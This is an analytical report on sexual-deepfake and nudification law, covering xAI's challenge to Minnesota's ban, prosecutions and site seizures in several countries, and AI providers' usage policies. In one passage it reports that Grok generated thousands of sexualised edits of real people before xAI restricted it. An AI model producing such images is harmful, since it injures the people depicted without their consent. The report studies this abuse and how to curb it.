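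However, xAI may not need any speech of its own, because the overbreadth doctrine can let a company raise other people's rights. The state objects that xAI cannot represent its users when it bans nudification and has sued some of them for it. That objection is good against men who make nude pictures of their colleagues, but an overbreadth claim depends on people whose pictures are lawful, such as satirists, and xAI wants to serve at least some of them. In 1988 the Supreme Court let booksellers raise their customers' First Amendment rights against a law on displaying sexual material. xAI's position is similar enough that it probably has standing.

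If the law restricts speech, the court must then decide whether it is content-neutral and so faces only intermediate scrutiny. The state argues that the law targets the "weaponization" of nudity rather than any idea, and that it treats nudified images of politicians and pop stars alike. The state also cites rulings that upheld restrictions on nude dancing because of the dancing's effects on the surrounding area.

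These arguments show that Minnesota's law doesn't favor one opinion over another, but such a law can still single out a subject. Applying this one requires checking whether a picture shows an intimate part. The nude-dancing cases concerned side effects such as crime near clubs, whereas here the picture itself causes the injury. If a court accepts that the images are speech, it will probably apply strict scrutiny, as the Minnesota Supreme Court did in *Casillas* to the state's law on authentic images.

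### xAI's objections to the law's reach

xAI's remaining objections concern what the law leaves out. It has no exception for consent. The state supports its answer, that a willing adult can simply take the photograph she wants, with another point from *Green*, where the court was unmoved by the example of a teacher who needed to break a DVD's copy protection to show a clip in class, because the teacher could use an ordinary player.

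That answer works for someone who wants a picture of her body as it is, but not for a patient who wants to see how she might look after surgery or a shopper trying on swimwear through an app. Neither can photograph a result that does not exist yet. The state could have made a stronger argument that providers cannot reliably check consent, so an exception for consent would protect anyone willing to lie about it.

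xAI's objection to strict liability is more serious. It says that a company can prohibit nudification, enforce the prohibition and still owe $500,000 because one user found a way around it. The state replies that xAI cannot deliberately ignore misuse. xAI reports in its own complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, so it knows that people misuse the tool.

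But knowing that some users will succeed is different from knowing about a particular image. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they knew nothing about, because a cautious seller would stock only what he had inspected. An image provider has a similar incentive to refuse requests that come close to what the law prohibits. The analogy is imperfect because *Smith* concerned a criminal penalty, and a provider's software makes the picture and can check it before delivery. A court could therefore expect more of xAI than of a bookseller without requiring it to block every prohibited image.

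The lack of a safe harbour makes this worse. Under the UK and EU rules, whether a company is liable can depend on how good its safeguards are. In Minnesota, good safeguards reduce the number of violations but do not excuse the ones that remain, so a careful company is as liable as a careless one for the same image.

xAI also argues that the state has a different and weaker interest in stopping images that nobody publishes. The state offers two replies. One is that Grok disseminates an image as soon as it delivers it to the user who asked for it. This is a stretch, because the user may be the only person who ever sees it. The other is that the injury to dignity happens when the software makes the picture, whether or not the woman knows. That is the better reply, and the testimony of the women in Minnesota supports it, but the state rulings on intimate images concerned only disclosure.

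xAI objects that the law's term "intimate part" covers pictures with no nudity in any ordinary sense. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, an AI-generated picture of the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers. The state answers that a competitive swimmer who poses in a swimming costume has chosen to appear that way, while a fully clothed man whom software puts in the same costume has not. This explains why an edit can be wrong even if it would be unremarkable as a photograph, but not why the law should treat a bare chest on a governor as severely as explicit pornography of a private woman. As a fallback, the state asks the federal court to let the Minnesota Supreme Court interpret the term, which could produce a narrower reading.

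Finally, the law has no exceptions for art, medicine, journalism or politics. The state says that the law restricts the technology, not the message, and that satirists can use the exemption for skilled work. That exemption protects only people who have the skill or can afford to hire someone who does. It also protects skilled abusers. A man who spends an evening retouching a colleague's photograph may injure her as badly as one who types a prompt, yet his software remains legal. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop abuse on a large scale, but it weakens the state's claim that the law targets the injury to dignity.

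### Strict scrutiny and the burden of a facial challenge

Even under strict scrutiny, the state starts from a strong position because xAI does not seriously dispute that Minnesota has a compelling interest. The parties dispute whether a less restrictive law would work as well, and xAI points to Minnesota's 2023 law on sharing sexual deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

In its reply, the state compares these laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. Removal helps only after someone has found the image, and prosecution requires an offender the police can identify and reach. The state also cites xAI's figures on suspended accounts and reports as evidence that existing laws have not stopped the abuse. This is a persuasive case for regulating tools as well as users.

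It is less persuasive as a case for this law. The state's brief addresses the alternatives xAI raised, which were existing laws. Minnesota would have more trouble with a comparison to a tool ban that has a consent exception and a safeguards defence, since the European Union has adopted one. Minnesota would have to show that such a law would protect people less well. The state takes its argument that "targeted blocking" is less restrictive than a ban from *United States v. Playboy* (2000), but the Supreme Court there meant blocking at the request of individual households, and it struck down the broader rule Congress had imposed on everyone.

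xAI's greatest difficulty may be that it has challenged the whole law before anyone has enforced it, and so faces the comparison of applications that *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. The state argues that xAI offers a few colourful examples and no evidence of how common they are.

The state overstates how many of the ban's applications are constitutionally safe. It describes non-consensual sexual images as "constitutionally unprotected" and cites *Casillas*, but that court upheld the statute only after applying strict scrutiny. The state also relies on *Ferber* for generated images of children, although the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a morphed image in *Anderson*. The state may still be able to prohibit nearly all of this material, but it has to justify the prohibition under strict scrutiny.

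Whether xAI can meet its burden depends on what kinds of images the law covers and in what proportions, and most of that data is in xAI's own logs. If the images are overwhelmingly nudes of people who did not consent, a few pictures of sumo wrestlers will not invalidate the law. The challenge looks much stronger if most of them show men without shirts and women trying on bikinis. xAI could also limit its claim to particular kinds of image once the state has penalised it, or credibly threatened to, for producing them.

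### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. A website that only hosted users' pictures would have an obvious defence under it. But AI Challenge Watch lists the First Amendment as xAI's only legal theory, and the state's brief on the injunction does not discuss Section 230, so the case has not tested how the statute applies to image generators.

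The defence would be difficult for xAI because a company loses the protection for content it helped to create, even in part. When a user uploads a clothed photograph and asks for a nude, the user provides the face and the idea, but the software generates the nude body, which is what Minnesota's law prohibits. xAI would reply that the user is the creator and the software only follows instructions, as a word processor does. However, a word processor does not add content that its user left out.

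The issue is also awkward for the state. It argues that xAI has no speech of its own because Grok only helps users make their content, which is close to what xAI would need to prove under Section 230. The state supports this point by quoting *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 decision that gave a website Section 230 protection. If xAI raises the defence later, perhaps when a victim sues, Minnesota will have to explain why the company creates enough of the content to lose its immunity but not enough to count as a speaker.

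### What a redraft could fix

Minnesota's legislature could answer most of xAI's objections by amending the law, but each change would let some harmful images or tools through.

| Change | Cost to the law's reach |
|---|---|
| Exempt pictures made with verified, explicit consent | Nudification tools could stay on the market, and some users would fake or coerce consent |
| Require that the provider knew of the misuse or was reckless about it | Victims would need evidence from inside the company |
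| Add a defence for reasonable safeguards | A woman whose image got past a good filter could not recover from the provider |
| Cover only published images | A provider would rarely know whether it had broken the law, and women who cannot trace their images would lose most of its protection |
| Cover only bare genitals, buttocks and female nipples | Most underwear and bikini edits would become lawful |
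| Exempt satire, journalism and medicine | Providers would have to judge a user's purpose, and abusers would claim to be satirists |

The safeguards defence is the best trade-off. It would address the objections about strict liability and the missing safe harbour, and it would barely weaken the law against the apps that prompted it, because a business that advertises undressing strangers has no serious safeguards to point to. It would also give providers a reason to improve their filters beyond reducing the number of fines.

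A narrower list of body parts would remove xAI's most effective examples. The legislature could keep underwear on the list and drop ordinary swimwear and bare male chests, as the UK has done, but the ban would then allow bikini edits of women who never agreed to them. A consent exception is worth adding only if providers must verify consent, because the market for abusive tools would reopen if users only had to tick a box.

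Minnesota should resist a publication requirement. The state already has a law against sharing sexual deepfakes, so a tool ban that applied only after an image was shared would add little. Covering unpublished images leaves the hardest constitutional question in the case unresolved, but covering them is also the main reason to regulate the tool.

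## Enforcement against individuals, websites and platforms

Most enforcement so far has used laws against publishing fakes rather than bans on the tools that make them. US authorities have obtained a 15-year sentence in the first case to include a conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and have seized 14 websites or domains that hosted celebrity fakes. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued or fined a platform for failing in its duty to remove an image.

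### The first cases under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of minors. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women over about six months with authentic and AI-generated nude pictures. He sent a sexual fake of one woman to her co-workers and threatened to circulate other fakes unless the victims' mothers sent him nude photographs. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so a better filter on any one of them would probably not have stopped him.

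Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that in September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. The forgery offence accounts for little of that sentence, because its maximum for a fake of an adult is two years. The obscenity charge carries much heavier penalties. The forgery count could also cover at most the last few weeks of the harassment, because the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and federal authorities arrested Strahler that June.

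Lack of consent and harm would have been easy to prove against Strahler because he had threatened his victims. Realism might have been harder. Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that one woman thought the fakes looked glossy and mismatched, and that the body did not look like hers. At a trial, Strahler could have argued that such pictures were distinguishable from authentic ones. The prosecutor would have answered that the test is how the pictures look to a reasonable person, not to a woman who knows her own body. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide the question.

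The police found him without much trouble, even though he had sent the messages from unknown numbers while posing as a sympathetic friend. He confessed when officers questioned him two days after the woman contacted them, but then he kept going. Cole recounts that police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and again in April, and released him both times. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. The local police handed the case to the FBI only after more women came forward in June.

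Two other prosecutions will test the Act more directly, because the forgery offence is the only charge. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old man from Texas in separate cases. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that the older man had published at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women, and that his material had drawn millions of views. It alleges that the younger man had published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them private individuals. Neither had been tried when Beck surveyed the cases in July.

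Neither man is accused of sending fakes to the women themselves, so the prosecutors may have to prove actual harm instead of an intent to cause it. Harm is easier to prove if the victim has found the albums. Some of the women are politicians, so the defence could argue that the albums involve a matter of public concern, but that argument is probably weak if they contain no political comment.

The younger man's albums, which allegedly contained ordinary pictures of identifiable people that "morph into" sexual ones, are also relevant to the realism test. Such a sequence helps the prosecutor by showing who the woman is and what the software added. But it also lets every viewer see that the sexual part is fake, so the defence could argue that nobody viewing the whole sequence would mistake it for an authentic recording. A court would have to decide whether to apply the test to the whole sequence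 or only to its final frames.

When the victims are minors, prosecutors often do not need the new Act. They can use older law, which does not require proof of publication or harm. The Justice Department's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old Iowa man was sentenced in July 2026 for receiving child pornography and for 11 counts of cyberstalking. He had used AI to make illegal images of real minors, and there were 13 victims.

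### A civil penalty in Australia and mass arrests in South Korea

Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, brought a civil case against Anthony Rotondo, who had posted sexual fakes of prominent Australian women on a large deepfake site that has since closed. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs. The Online Safety Act 2021 prohibits posting an intimate image of a person without their consent, even if the image has been altered. The case therefore depended on whether Rotondo had posted the images and whether the women had consented. The regulator did not have to prove that he intended harm, and it had to meet the civil standard of proof rather than the criminal one.

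Rotondo was living in the Philippines when the regulator told him to remove the images, and he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. He misread the statute, which applies if either the person posting or the person depicted ordinarily lives in Australia, but the notice had little practical effect on him until he travelled there. A fine also works only if the offender can pay it, and it does not remove copies that other people have saved.

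South Korea has acted against far more people. Its National Police Agency reported that it caught 963 suspects in deepfake sex crimes between late August 2024 and the end of March 2025. Of these, 669 were teenagers and 228 were in their twenties, so 93 percent were under thirty. The 669 teenagers included 72 children under fourteen, who are too young for criminal punishment in Korea.

The figures can't show how many of the arrests resulted from the September 2024 reform, under which prosecutors no longer had to prove an intent to distribute. The police had begun a special crackdown a month earlier, and many more victims were reporting after the scandal over Telegram groups. The figures also count suspects, not convictions.

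### Seizing websites

Arresting uploaders one at a time is slow when a single site holds hundreds of thousands of pictures. In June 2026 the US government seized two domains that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, the first seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people, with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month.

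The Act allows forfeiture of property used to facilitate a violation, which can include a website's domain, the address that visitors type. After a seizure, the domain leads to a government notice. Forfeiture helps with sites where users upload the pictures, because the government can act against the domain without first proving that the owner published any particular fake.

According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the judge who issued the warrant found probable cause to believe that people were using the domains to violate the Act. For the element of harm, investigators had a February interview in which one of the women said the images were forged and had harmed her psychologically. One witness was enough for a warrant, but a prosecutor who charged the owner over hundreds of women would need much more evidence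 of harm.

According to the affidavit TechSpot describes, the site's landing page called its contents digitally retouched and altered photographs. This bears on the unsettled question of whether an openly labelled fake can be a digital forgery. The judge evidently did not think the disclosure ruled that out. But probable cause is a low standard, and judges normally issue such warrants after hearing only the government, so the judge may never have heard the owner's best argument.

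An arrest made the seizure more serious for the operators, since it would have been only a modest inconvenience if they could have moved the files to a new address. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site, and the Americans shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. French police then arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom they accuse of helping to run the site, and seized cryptocurrency.

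Three months later the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 more sites. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that they showed about 1,200 people in "hyper-realistic" sexual images. Bragg's office believes this was the largest seizure of its kind. That can only refer to the number of sites, because the two domains seized in June involved more than ten times as many people.

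Bragg relied on a 2023 New York law. The state's offence covers digitally created images but requires intent to harm the depicted person's emotional, financial or physical welfare. The owner of a celebrity site could argue that he wanted advertising revenue and did not intend to harm the women. That defence is weaker under the federal Act, because prosecutors can prove actual harm instead of intended harm. When Bragg spoke, his office was still investigating the people who ran and used the sites, so nobody had yet tested the intent requirement in court.

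He also took a wide view of his jurisdiction, telling victims that his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan", which is true of almost every public website. The National Association of Attorneys General had noted in 2025 that states often struggle to make platforms remove content because the domains are in another state or country. Both can be true, because a prosecutor may have legal authority over a crime on a website that people can view in his district and still have nobody to arrest and no company to serve with an order.

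In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued 16 nudification websites, which create fake images, rather than the sites that host them. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers treat a breach of other laws as an unlawful business practice. The case therefore concerned how the operators ran their business, and the city did not have to trace each fake image to a customer who had published it. In 2025 one operator agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop, and the city attorney's office said that ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. That number may overstate how many tools disappeared, because a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else.

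Lawsuits against operators did not remove all nudification apps from the market. Beck reports that on 16 July 2026, Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 such apps from their app stores. Both companies have headquarters in California and are much easier to find than the apps' owners, and ordinary users come across these products through their stores.

### The removal duty since May 2026

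The FTC began enforcing the 48-hour removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026). People can use it to report a platform that ignored a valid request or never set up a way to make one. The week before, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the duty.

On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying they appeared to be breaking the law by giving people no process for requesting removal. Companies that do not comply could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 requests could face up to about $5.3 million in penalties.

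The letters addressed these businesses indirectly, through the removal duty, which does not forbid anyone to offer a nudification tool. A company could therefore satisfy the complaint in the letter by adding a request form and answering requests promptly. The form would be of little use to a woman whose fake image went straight to the customer who ordered it, because she would have no posted image to identify in a request. The FTC also told the companies that the letters were not a formal determination that they had broken the law.

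The public record after that is sparse. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to complain. By early December, no suit or penalty had become public, nor had any overall figures for how many requests platforms receive or meet on time. This lack of information is consistent with both good compliance and slow enforcement. Complaints alone would not show which explanation is right, because they record platforms' failures but not their successes, and nobody complains to the FTC about a lawful picture that a platform removed by mistake.

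The best evidence that a legal duty changes what platforms do predates the Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

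A difference of 25 to 0 is too large to be chance. The most likely explanation is that copyright law protects a platform from liability only if it acts quickly on a valid notice, whereas X then faced no comparable federal duty over intimate images. Still, the experiment covered one platform during one period, and the people in the pictures were invented. X may have had different staff or software for the two kinds of report, and a real woman who could prove her identity might have had more success.

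Copyright was never a good remedy for victims of fakes. A woman usually owns the copyright in a selfie but not in a photograph that someone else took, and if a generator made the picture from her name, she has no photograph to claim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets her request removal because she is the person shown. Repeating the experiment could show whether X now treats copyright requests and requests under the Act alike, but this would be hard because only the person shown or her representative can make a request under the Act.

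### Nudification sites on the first day of the EU ban

The EU's ban on nudification systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the check from Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. The ten sites together drew more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU.

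The measure records only whether a page was available on one afternoon. The October figures count visits, including repeat visits and those by people who made nothing. They also predate the ban, so they cannot show any effect it had. The researchers warned that the remaining sites lacked meaningful safeguards. This matters more than availability because a site that reliably prevented non-consensual images could lawfully stay online.

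The result suited the Greens, who wanted to press for faster enforcement, but there is no particular reason to doubt it, since anyone could have checked whether the sites loaded. Its timing is open to fair criticism, because an authority has to investigate a company before fining it, and no authority could have done that on the first day. But the sites had had since the summer to prepare, and nine of them apparently saw no need to withdraw.

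The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. This makes sense because an operator with a legal tie to a member state has more reason to fear the fines, but one site is not enough to show a pattern. Meanwhile, the European Commission sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of such tools. As in San Francisco, the authorities turned early to the companies that lead customers to the sites. Repeating the check in mid-2027 would provide much better evidence about the ban than the first check could.

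### Which obstacles better wording could remove

Drafters can do more about proof of source than about any other obstacle. Under a likeness-based definition, a prosecutor does not have to find the original photograph, and none of the American forgery cases depended on one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act creates another difficulty because it sets different elements for authentic images and forgeries. Strahler sent his victims both kinds. One woman recognised some of the pictures as ones she had taken, but victims will not always be able to tell which are authentic, and fakes are improving. In such cases the prosecutor has to charge both offences and hope that the jury can tell which pictures are authentic and which are forged.

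The Justice Department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) concerns two domains that sold intimate pictures and advertised them as stolen from hacked social media accounts. The advertising was evidence that the pictures were authentic and that the people in them had not agreed, but legislators should not count on offenders to supply such evidence. The law of England and Wales uses one sharing offence for a photograph that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, so a court does not have to decide whether it is real.

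Lawmakers could also word the law to cover milder fakes. Cole notes that in August 2026, 404 Media reported that slightly altered pictures of women in the public eye were spreading on X, often showing them in more revealing clothes than they had worn. Most of these pictures fall below the federal threshold, so neither prosecutors nor the FTC can do much about them. A lower threshold would change that, but it would raise the same constitutional problems as Minnesota's definition.

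Copies are hard to remove partly because of how the law is drafted. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable effort to remove identical copies. The National Law Review reports that the FTC recommends hashing, in which software computes a short fingerprint from a picture and checks new uploads for it. Cropping the picture or saving it again changes the simplest fingerprints, but more tolerant ones can still match it. Congress could replace "identical" with "substantially identical" and require platforms to block repeat uploads. Tolerant matching makes mistakes, so people would need a way to contest them.

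A newly generated fake falls outside any definition of a copy. Takedown laws also cannot retrieve files from private phones, and when a popular site closes, its users keep whatever they have saved.

Tougher sentences do little about young offenders. South Korea's seven-year maximum has no effect on a suspect of thirteen, and a fifteen-year-old who makes a fake of a classmate has probably not looked up the penalty. A legislature can provide an alternative to prosecution, such as a requirement to delete the images and attend a course, and can require schools to act on reports. These provisions would help after the event, but preventing the next case depends more on whether a teenager can find a free tool in an app store, which is the best practical argument for regulating the supply of tools.

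In the American cases, ordinary police work often overcame anonymity, which looks like the hardest obstacle to enforcement. Strahler's victim knew him. Beck reports that the FBI identified the man from New Jersey by connecting driving-licence records with his profile picture on the adult site where he allegedly posted. But these cases include only people who were caught, and a careful uploader who uses no photograph of himself and leaves no payment record may never be. A statute can require services to record who ordered an image, with some loss of privacy, but an offshore service will not keep those records and a model running on a home computer has none.

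Drafting can do little about foreign operators. A legislature can give its courts jurisdiction whenever the victim lives in the country, as Australia did, which removes an argument like Rotondo's, but it cannot make another government arrest someone. US authorities could seize the two domains in June because a US company manages all addresses ending in ".com", but an operator can choose an ending that another country controls. The arrest in Nice required police in three countries to cooperate on a site that depicted heads of state and first ladies. A schoolteacher depicted on a small offshore site will struggle to get the same attention, whatever her country's statute says.

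## What AI providers' written policies prohibit

An AI company can act against someone who makes sexual fakes by refusing the request or closing the account, without needing a suspect's name or a foreign government's help. It uses written policies to tell customers what it intends to refuse, and in some respects these policies are stricter than any of the laws on fakes of adults.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines an acceptable use policy as a developer's rules for how people can and cannot use its model. The policy binds customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking it. Some companies also publish guidelines on what the model should produce. A model may refuse a request that doesn't violate the customer's acceptable use policy.

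### Four policies compared

Google and Anthropic ban sexually explicit material whether or not it shows a real person. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, prohibits sexually explicit content, such as content made for "pornography or sexual gratification". It separately prohibits content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Google's undated *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* adds that the Gemini chatbot should not produce erotic content or show sexual body parts "in an explicit manner". Both documents allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work.

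Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, has no such exception. It forbids customers from depicting sex acts, generating content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, or engaging in "erotic chats". The list does not mention nudity by itself, so a nonsexual life drawing seems to be allowed. A separate clause prohibits creating, distributing or threatening to share NCII, and also covers "tools designed to produce it". Programmers use Anthropic's Claude models to write software, and anyone who asks Claude to code a nudification app breaks the policy even if they never request a picture.

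xAI, which now publishes its policies under the name SpaceXSI, distinguishes between real and fictional people. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons", altering a real person's likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context", and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". It has no rule against sexual images of invented adults. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, warn that some features may produce "sexual situations". Elon Musk has defended this approach, saying that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. He compared it to what viewers see in R-rated films.

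For OpenAI, the deciding factor is consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit "non-consensual intimate content" and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They contain no general ban on sexual content involving adults.

OpenAI's models also follow the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the strictest category in the 2025 version, prohibited content, contained only sexual content involving minors. The model could not even transform such material when a user supplied it. Erotica was in a less strict category of content, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts.

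The table compares the usage policies on the parts of a prohibition that statutes also have to settle.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images of invented adults | No general ban | Banned | Banned, with possible exceptions | No general ban |
| Intimate images of real adults | Banned without consent | Banned without consent, and always if explicit | Banned without consent, and usually if explicit | Banned, with the effect of consent unclear |
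| Source photograph required | No | No | No | Only in one clause, arguably |
| Realism test | Only in the likeness rule | No | No | No |
| Separate rule on sexual images of public figures | No | No | No | No |
| Exception for art or education | None stated | None stated | At Google's discretion | None stated |

These policies do not depend on a source photograph, so they avoid most of the trouble that Minnesota's 2026 definition has with pictures generated from a name. SpaceXSI's clause on "altering" an image or likeness comes closest to requiring a source image, but SpaceXSI also bans pornographic likenesses, which covers new pictures.

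The policies also don't define what counts as "intimate". OpenAI's wording, for example, leaves it unclear whether images of people in underwear qualify. OpenAI's word "content" is broader than "imagery", so its rule could also apply to a sexual story about a real colleague or a sexual recording in her cloned voice.

None of the four gives politicians or celebrities less protection from sexual images than anyone else. OpenAI has treated public figures differently for ordinary pictures. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, an older OpenAI page about its 4o image generator, let them opt out of being depicted by submitting a form. The same page prohibited NCII without requiring anyone to object first. This division is sensible because a nude picture may harm an actress before she knows the tool exists, while she can tolerate an unwanted portrait until her form is processed.

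### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

xAI changed its rules on real people the most. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect from 2 January 2025, already prohibited pornographic likenesses and violations of privacy, but it did not mention undressing anyone. A user who edited a colleague's photograph to show her in underwear could argue that the result was not pornographic. He would then have had to explain why it did not violate her privacy.

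Many users made edits of this kind around the end of 2025. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports at least 20,000 offending Grok images since 25 December. On 14 January 2026, after widespread criticism, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

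According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X's new restriction banned such edits in every country, but the company said Grok would refuse to generate new pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where those pictures were illegal. In effect, X adopted a derivation-based rule worldwide and a likeness-based rule country by country. Ease of detection might justify the difference, because an uploaded photograph is direct evidence that a real person is involved, whereas many people may share a typed name. The injury to the person shown does not justify it, since she has the same complaint about either picture.

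xAI later added the words about nudification to its written policy. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record from a service that monitors company terms, first captured the clause on 12 July. xAI may have added it earlier, but the capture shows that the clause predates both the company's lawsuit against Minnesota and the date the state's ban took effect. The policy gives no specific reason for the change. It states only that the company's rules will evolve as its service, its users and its knowledge change.

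SpaceXSI states that the consumer terms do not govern the use of Grok on X, where users must instead accept X's own terms. Which rules applied to a particular picture therefore depends on where the user made it.

The other companies mostly describe their changes as clarifications. In its changelog, OpenAI describes its October 2025 revision as a move to one set of policies for all its products, and its October 2026 revision partly as a clarification of protections for children and teenagers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of that year's changes as clarifications, with new examples to reflect the longer and more independent work that Claude now does. When Google first named NCII in December 2024, its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* stated that the revision introduced no new policies.

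These explanations are plausible, since a general ban on violating privacy or producing pornography already covers many sexual fakes. They also suit the companies, because a company that calls a rule a clarification can still penalise customers for what they did before the revision and does not have to admit that its old rules allowed it.

### Three hard cases under three policies

The edited photograph in case 1 breaks all four policies. Cases 4, 5 and 6 better show how the policies differ, particularly OpenAI's reliance on consent, Google's broad ban with exceptions, and SpaceXSI's distinction between real and fictional people.

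In case 5, an artist publishes an obviously drawn nude of a politician. The laws on fakes of adults don't cover the drawing because it fails their realism tests. SpaceXSI's policy has no such test and no exception for satire, so the drawing breaks its rule against showing a real person in an "intimate or sexual context". Google's policy prohibits "the insulting of others" as well as NCII, and a nude caricature is usually meant to insult, so the artist would need Google to apply its artistic exception.

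OpenAI's policy is harder to interpret. The drawing does not break the likeness rule, because nobody could mistake it for an authentic picture. But the rule on non-consensual intimate content has no realism requirement, and the politician has not consented. The artist could argue that a drawing reveals nothing intimate about him. OpenAI could answer that it included a realism requirement only in the likeness rule. A company that wanted to permit political cartoons could add a few words saying so.

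**Accidental resemblance to a real person.** In case 4, a user generates a nude of an invented person that turns out to resemble a real woman. OpenAI's usage policies do not prohibit the original request, because it involves an adult and no real person's likeness. Google's policy allows or prohibits the request depending on whether the picture is artistic or pornographic, and the resemblance makes no difference at first. SpaceXSI's policy generally allows adult fiction. Its clause on pornographic likenesses refers to "persons", while its clause on nudification refers to "real persons", but the likeness clause almost certainly means real people too, because it appears in a list of ways to violate someone's privacy or right of publicity. None of this wording requires the user to have known about the resemblance. Once he learns of it and publishes the picture under her name, he has a much weaker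 defence under all three policies.

In case 6, a woman asks a tool to change her dress to a bikini in a photograph of herself. OpenAI's policy allows this because she consents. Google's policy allows it because an ordinary bikini picture is not sexually explicit. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page gives the use of someone's image without consent as an example of misuse, which does not apply here because she consents.

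SpaceXSI's policy is the least clear on this case. Swapping a dress for a bikini is arguably "undressing" a real person, and the clause does not mention consent. The woman could point out that the clause concerns violations of privacy and publicity, and that editing a picture of herself violates neither. The January restriction on X is even stricter, because the announcement made no exception for people editing their own pictures. xAI has attacked Minnesota's ban for lacking a consent exception, yet its own rule does not clearly have one. The two positions are compatible, since a company may refuse to offer a service even if the Constitution bars a state from banning it, but the rule suggests that xAI also finds consent hard to build into a safeguard.

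### Why a company may be stricter than a legislature

Google can ban all pornography from its products without satisfying strict scrutiny, because the First Amendment does not bind it. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, believes that public pressure, reputational risk and possible lawsuits give xAI powerful incentives to improve its safeguards. On this view, private rules can reduce abusive synthetic sexual imagery of real people without giving the government more power over speech.

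A company can also use this freedom to be more permissive. Customers pay for adult content, and a provider that wants the revenue may allow anything the law does not forbid. Competition therefore does not reliably produce strict rules, which is one reason legislatures have acted.

A company also has practical reasons for a broad ban. One is that consent is hard to verify. SpaceXSI deals with this in its terms by making users promise that they have all the necessary consents for any likeness they supply. The promise helps the company shift blame to a user who lied, but it does not stop the picture from being made or give the woman in it any contractual rights.

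Identifying real people is also difficult. Suppose a service receives a million requests a month for nude images of adults, and 20,000 of those requests are for images of a real person who has not agreed. A filter that catches 95 percent of the 20,000 still lets 1,000 through. If it wrongly blocks 5 percent of the remaining 980,000, it also refuses 49,000 legitimate requests. A better filter would reduce both errors, but a list of famous faces would not help it recognise private individuals.

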